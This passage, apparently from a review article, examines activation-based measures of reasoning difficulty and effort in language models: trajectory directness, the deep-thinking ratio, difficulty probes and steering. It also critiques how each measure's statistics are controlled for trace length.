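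Wang proposes an experiment that does not rely on effort settings. Researchers would run one model many times on the same problem, assign each run a random token budget, and make the model answer when the budget ran out. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, the extra reasoning would be useful on average, even if many long attempts still failed. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra length would reflect the model's tendency to keep reasoning beyond what the problem requires.

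## Internal measures of difficulty and effort that do not count tokens

A token count can't separate useful work from padding, so researchers have looked in the activations for other signs of how hard a problem is or how much work the model is doing on it. Such a measure adds information beyond a token count only if it still tracks difficulty among traces of the same length.

### The path of the activations

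*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) examines how the residual stream changes as a model writes. The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability. Boolean satisfiability problems involve determining whether any choice of true and false values meets every condition in a set.

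They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it, using the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each model *j* an ability θⱼ and each problem *i* a difficulty *b*ᵢ, and fits both to the results:

P(model *j* solves problem *i*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b*ᵢ − θⱼ))

A model with an ability of 1 solves a problem of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time, and one of difficulty 2 about 27%. The difficulty estimates had moderate rank correlations with existing labels, at 0.55 for contest ratings of the programming problems, 0.42 for the MATH levels and 0.56 for the number of conditions in a satisfiability problem. The estimates describe how hard a problem is for models in general, which may differ from how hard it is for the particular model writing the trace.

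The researchers stored the residual-stream vector at every tenth token of a trace, in five layers. The stored vectors form a path, and its directness is

*D* = distance from first state to last state / total distance travelled

A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) has a length of 7 and a net displacement of 5, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for a straight path.

Long paths score low on directness simply because they have more steps. If every step had the same size and a random direction, net displacement would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so directness would be about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems get longer traces, so their paths would be less direct even if difficulty had no other effect on the activations. In the reasoning models, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness on programming problems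 was −0.73.

### Removing length by regression

To remove the effect of length, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of the trace length *N*, separately for each model and layer:

*D̂* = β₀ + β₁ log *N*

They then correlated difficulty with the residual, *D* − *D̂*. Suppose the line predicts a directness of 0.050 for a 1,000-token trace and 0.020 for an 8,000-token one. If an easy problem's 1,000-token trace scores 0.048 and a hard problem's 8,000-token trace scores 0.025, the hard problem's path is less direct than the easy problem's but more direct than expected for its length.

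This correction reversed the sign of the correlation on programming problems. The table shows the median for each group of models after correction.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Only the programming results clearly separate the two kinds of model. All six reasoning models had positive correlations there. On satisfiability problems, the ordinary models showed nearly the same pattern as the reasoning models, so training for long reasoning can't explain it.

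Wrong answers don't explain the programming result. The reasoning models' median correlation was still +0.40 among traces that ended in a correct answer, and +0.10 among those that ended in a wrong one.

The form of the correction is a bigger concern. Activations probably stay within a limited region, so net displacement may stop growing in long traces, which would make directness inversely proportional to length. For example, directness might be 0.016 at 1,000 tokens, 0.004 at 4,000 and 0.001 at 16,000. The best straight line against log length predicts 0.0145, 0.007 and −0.0005. The longest traces then look more direct than expected and the middle ones less direct, although they differ only in length. In a set with many medium and hard problems, this error alone could create a positive correlation between corrected directness and difficulty. The error would also be larger in reasoning models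 if their traces vary more in length.

Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections. The models' correlations under the log correction agreed closely with those from a correction based on 1/√*N* (0.96). Taking logarithms of both quantities would handle the inverse relationship in the example exactly, but the correlations it produced were unrelated to those under the log correction (−0.003). Comparing traces within bands of similar length tended to put the models in the opposite order (−0.62). The researchers report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming problems remained under all four corrections, though its size varied. The existence of the gap is therefore better supported than the figure of +0.41.

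It's also unclear what a more direct path means. On programming problems, the correlation was already present in the first tenth of the trace and hardly changed afterwards, so it doesn't seem to reflect how the whole solution unfolds. Gjølbye and colleagues had three small language models label every sentence, and in the distilled models the corrected correlation was associated with more changes of strategy and more expressions of uncertainty. This is surprising, because one might expect a model that keeps changing its approach to take a less direct path.

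### Erasing and steering a difficulty direction

Harder problems might have more direct paths because the activations move along a direction that represents difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear probe for difficulty to the distilled 7B model's activations and removing the probe's direction from the recorded states. The corrected correlation between difficulty and directness changed by less than 0.03%. They then removed further directions until a probe could hardly predict difficulty. On programming problems, this took three rounds and lowered the share of variation in difficulty that the probe explained from 21.5% to 1.2%, while the correlation went from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

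We should expect this test to show little change however the model uses the direction. The activations have 3,584 entries, so if the movement is spread evenly, any one direction accounts for about 0.03% of its squared distance. The researchers removed the directions from stored activations and didn't run the model on the altered ones. The result shows that movement along these directions doesn't produce the correlation, but the model might still use them to decide what to write, and that text affects the path the activations take.

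Steering can test for that. Adding the same vector to every state leaves the distances between states unchanged, so it can alter directness only through what the model then computes and writes. Gjølbye and colleagues steered the distilled 7B model along the probe's direction, a random direction and one at right angles to the probe's, by up to three standard deviations of the natural variation in difficulty. The corrected correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 with the probe's direction, from 0.26 to 0.43 with the random one and from 0.32 to 0.49 with the one at right angles. It did not rise or fall steadily with steering strength in any of the three directions.

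The test would have missed a moderate effect, because repeated runs of the same unsteered model can differ by about 0.2. With no steering (strength 0), the three series gave 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32.

Trace length also stayed within about 5% at every steering strength, whereas Sheng and colleagues lengthened and shortened the same model's traces with a vector built from difficulty labels. Gjølbye and colleagues had removed length from both the activations and the difficulty scores before fitting their probe. Their direction therefore reflects differences in difficulty that don't come with differences in length, which makes its failure to change length less surprising. They also steered at a single layer, while Sheng and colleagues steered at all of them. The traces averaged 38,000 to 41,000 tokens, more than the paper's stated sampling limit of 32,768, so this test must have used another limit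 or another way of counting. If many traces ran to a limit, steering could not have lengthened the average much.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also found that a probe could detect the spread of an error through a chain of thought from the model's activations, but that steering along the probe's direction changed the error rate no more than steering along random directions did.

### How late the model settles on each token

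Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measure effort across the model's layers rather than by the length of the trace. They apply the logit lens at every layer to get that layer's next-token probabilities. They count a token as easy if the probabilities in an early layer already resemble the final ones, and call it a deep-thinking token if the probabilities keep changing until the last few layers.

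They compare the probabilities at layer *l*, *p*ₗ, with those at the last layer, *p*_L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where *H* is entropy:

JSD(*p*_L, *p*ₗ) = *H*((*p*_L + *p*ₗ)/2) − ½*H*(*p*_L) − ½*H*(*p*ₗ)

With entropy in bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Suppose the last layer gives "13" a 100% probability of being the next token. If an earlier layer gives "13" and "12" 50% each, the divergence is 0.31. If it gives "13" only 20%, the divergence is 0.61.

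A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is at most 0.5. A token counts as deep-thinking if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers, which in a 36-layer model means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the response. In one of the paper's examples, words such as "and" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. A trace full of calculations may therefore have a high ratio because it contains many numbers.

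The definition also misses some late changes. If the prediction comes close to the final one at layer 10, then moves away and returns at layer 34, the token counts as settled at layer 10.

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on three mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, a 70B model distilled from R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They sampled 25 responses per question, sorted the responses into five equal groups by ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and test, and was negative in only two. The average correlation between token count and accuracy was −0.594.

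Correlations over five group averages can be high even when the effect is tiny. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54% in equal steps, the correlation would be 1. Token count also predicts accuracy better than the comparison suggests, because its sign can be reversed so that shorter responses score higher. Reversed token count has an average correlation of 0.594 and predicted accuracy better than the ratio did in 12 of the 32 combinations. The ratio has a higher average only because of GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where longer responses were more accurate on three of the four tests. Without that setting, reversed token count averages 0.75 and the ratio 0.68.

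The measure's correlation with accuracy also depends on which divergence it uses. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation changed from 0.869 to −0.698 when Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence. They attribute this to the flat predictions of early layers, which can make the KL divergence artificially small.

One of their examples shows why a ratio is hard to interpret as an amount of effort. The problem asks for the area of a rectangle inside a circle, given that two triangles have equal areas. In a 3,725-token response, GPT-OSS-120B found that the rectangle is twice as wide as it is high and got the right answer, 293. In a 27,724-token response to the same problem, it reached an equation it couldn't factor, wrote that it would output a placeholder, and answered 207. Deep-thinking tokens made up 19.0% of the short response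 and 13.9% of the long one, or about 710 and 3,850 tokens. If late settling is a sign of work, the wrong response took over five times as much work despite its lower ratio.

Consistent with this, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate at higher effort settings but had a lower ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that at these settings the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in the late layers. They caution against comparing ratios between models or settings.

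The ratio seems useful for choosing among responses to one question. Chen and colleagues started 48 responses, kept the half with the highest ratios, and returned the most common answer among them. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for keeping the shortest half and 92.7% for a vote among all 48. Across two models and four tests, choosing by ratio was never less accurate than keeping the shortest half. The mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, so the differences amount to about two problems at most.

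They computed the ratio for this selection from only the first 50 tokens, which worked as well on AIME 2025 as using the whole response. Fifty tokens are usually just enough to restate the problem and choose a starting point, so the ratio over them can't measure effort in the rest of the response, though it may indicate whether the model has made a good start.

### Directions for difficulty

A probe at the end of the prompt can't depend mechanically on the trace's length, because the trace doesn't exist yet. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained such probes on 60 models. For problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty estimated from human results. The best correlation was 0.81 for programming problems rated from human contest results, and 0.58 for GSM8K, where the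 difficulty scores came from the success of language models.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. But the datasets also differ in their range of difficulty, which could explain the result. GSM8K contains only grade-school problems, and problems of similar difficulty are harder to rank. Scoring the same AMC problems by both people's and models' success rates would separate the two explanations.

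These probes probably measure reasoning load poorly. A probe on a model with half a billion parameters scored 0.84 on the AMC problems, nearly as high as probes on models over a hundred times its size, although the small model presumably can't solve many of the problems. Recognising that a question looks like one from late in a competition may be enough to predict its human difficulty rating. The load on a model should also fall as the model improves, while human ratings stay the same. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to 76.2%, and probes for human difficulty stayed as accurate or improved.

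Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found that their probes' difficulty estimates had correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with human ratings on DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The probes also worked on partly written responses, where the estimate stayed roughly constant through the first three quarters of the response and dropped only at the end. An estimate of remaining work should fall as the model works, so the probe seems to reflect the type of problem for most of the response.

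The probes performed worse on new material. Without retraining, their predictions had rank correlations with the MATH difficulty levels of 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.25 for the distilled 7B model.

### Why steering towards "easier" can help or hurt

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500. Steering towards "easier" shortened its responses and raised its accuracy, while steering towards "harder" lengthened them and generally lowered accuracy. Sheng and colleagues found the same effects on length but mostly the opposite effects on accuracy.

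| | Lugoloobi and Russell | Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not trained for long reasoning | Distilled models of 1.5B to 32B, and QwQ-32B |
| Steering vector | Weights of a difficulty probe | Average for harder problems minus average for the easiest |
| Difficulty labels | People's results in competitions | MATH levels |
| Token where they read the activations | One of the last tokens of the prompt | Start-of-thinking token |
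| Steering strength | −3 to 3 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Accuracy when steered towards "easier" | Higher | Usually lower |
| Accuracy when steered towards "harder" | Usually lower | Slightly higher at moderate strengths |

The most likely explanation is how the models behave without steering. On many problems, the unsteered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B never gives an answer. In one problem, some positive numbers add up to 96, their squares to 144 and their cubes to 216, and the task is to find how many numbers there are. The unsteered model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the token limit. With steering at strength −3, it proposed solving the problem with Python code and answered 64, which is right (every number is 1.5). Anything that stops such loops makes responses shorter and more accurate, whether or not it changes the model's estimate of the problem's difficulty.

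This would also fit the one clear gain Sheng and colleagues got from shortening the reasoning, which was in a distilled 1.5B model that had often failed to finish. In their larger models, which usually finish, the same steering tended to remove reasoning the models needed.

The choice of vector might also matter, because a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference in means. Suppose one activation entry equals a problem's difficulty plus the amount of geometry in it, and another equals the amount of geometry alone. A probe finds the difficulty by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). If easy and hard problems contain the same amount of geometry on average, the difference in means is proportional to (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would then also change the geometry entry. The Python code in the steered responses could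 be a similar side effect. Lugoloobi and Russell don't report a random-direction control, so merely disturbing the activations might also have broken some of the loops.

The strengths in the two experiments aren't directly comparable. A strength of 3 multiplies the probe's weights, whose size depends on the scale of the difficulty scores and of the activations. A strength of 0.2 multiplies the gap between hard and easy problems, and the additions accumulate over the layers.

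Lee and colleagues found that even the direction of the effect on length can differ between models. They identified attention heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some of which respond to easy problems and others to hard ones. They multiplied the output of the "easy" heads by 0.1 and that of the "hard" heads by 2, which raised the probe's estimates of difficulty but made responses 3% to 15% shorter. They think the model tends to give up early on problems that seem hard.

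In a later test, the researchers compared this kind of change with changes to other heads of similar activation size. Relative to that control, the change meant to make problems seem harder shortened the distilled 7B model's responses by 101 tokens but lengthened Llama's by 289. In Llama, it had barely moved the difficulty estimate (0.003 on a scale where the problems run from about 3 to 9), so the extra length can't have come from a change in perceived difficulty, at least as this probe measures it. The selected heads also aren't very specific to difficulty. When the researchers tried to lower Qwen's difficulty estimate, changing random heads lowered it more than changing the selected ones did.

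To find out why the two steering experiments disagree on accuracy, researchers could use a pair of models that differ mainly in their training for reasoning. DeepSeek made its distilled 1.5B model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the two have the same architecture. Researchers would compute both kinds of vector in both models, using the same problems, labels and token position. They would add the vectors at the same layers and scale the strengths to the natural variation along each vector. They would also run a random-direction control and report accuracy separately for problems on which the unsteered model finishes and problems on which it loops.

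If steering towards "easier" helped only on problems where the model had looped, the conflict would come from how the model behaved before steering, and neither experiment would show that making a problem seem easier improves reasoning. If steering with the probe's weights raised accuracy on problems the model normally finishes, while steering with the difference in means lowered it, the choice of vector would explain the conflict. If the two models responded differently on problems that both normally finish, that would suggest that training for long reasoning had changed what the direction does.

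### Comparing problems at equal length

Lee and colleagues report that their probes' estimates had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.846 in Qwen, 0.866 in the distilled model and 0.820 in Llama. The correlations for response length were only 0.002, 0.246 and 0.101. Because length is so weakly correlated with difficulty, controlling for it can't lower the probes' correlations by much. Given these figures, the partial correlation must be at least 0.81 in all three models, whatever the correlation between the probes' estimates and response length.

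However, when Lee and colleagues controlled for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first token, the correlations fell to 0.10, 0.43 and 0.29. Much of the probe's signal therefore overlaps with simpler properties of the question and the model's first prediction. A probe that identified advanced topics could rate problems well on average without detecting that one problem takes this model far more reasoning than another on the same topic.

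Directness was designed for comparing traces of equal length, but the evidence is weakest under the strictest control for length. Gjølbye and colleagues also measured how unevenly the path bends, which they consider more stable across corrections. In the reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between this unevenness and difficulty was −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02 under the four corrections. If these figures follow the order the paper lists the methods in, the relationship almost disappears when traces are compared only with others of similar length. Such comparisons cover narrower ranges of difficulty, which weakens any correlation, so the drop doesn't prove that length explains the whole relationship.

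Nobody has reported a test of the deep-thinking ratio at equal length, and Chen and colleagues relate it to accuracy instead of difficulty. Their groups also mix questions, so high ratios may go with right answers partly because easy questions produce high ratios. In that case, the ratio would fall as problems get harder, when a measure of load should rise. Correlating each question's average ratio with its success rate would show whether this happens.

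All these studies measure difficulty or accuracy, neither of which is the same as the load on a particular model. The minimum sufficient budget, the fewest reasoning tokens the model needs to answer correctly, is a closer measure of load. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each of two problems but could have answered the first correctly after 600 and the second only after 1,800. A measure of load should be higher for the second problem. Researchers could collect many such pairs from one open-weight model and check how often directness, the deep-thinking ratio and a difficulty probe rank the two problems in each pair correctly.
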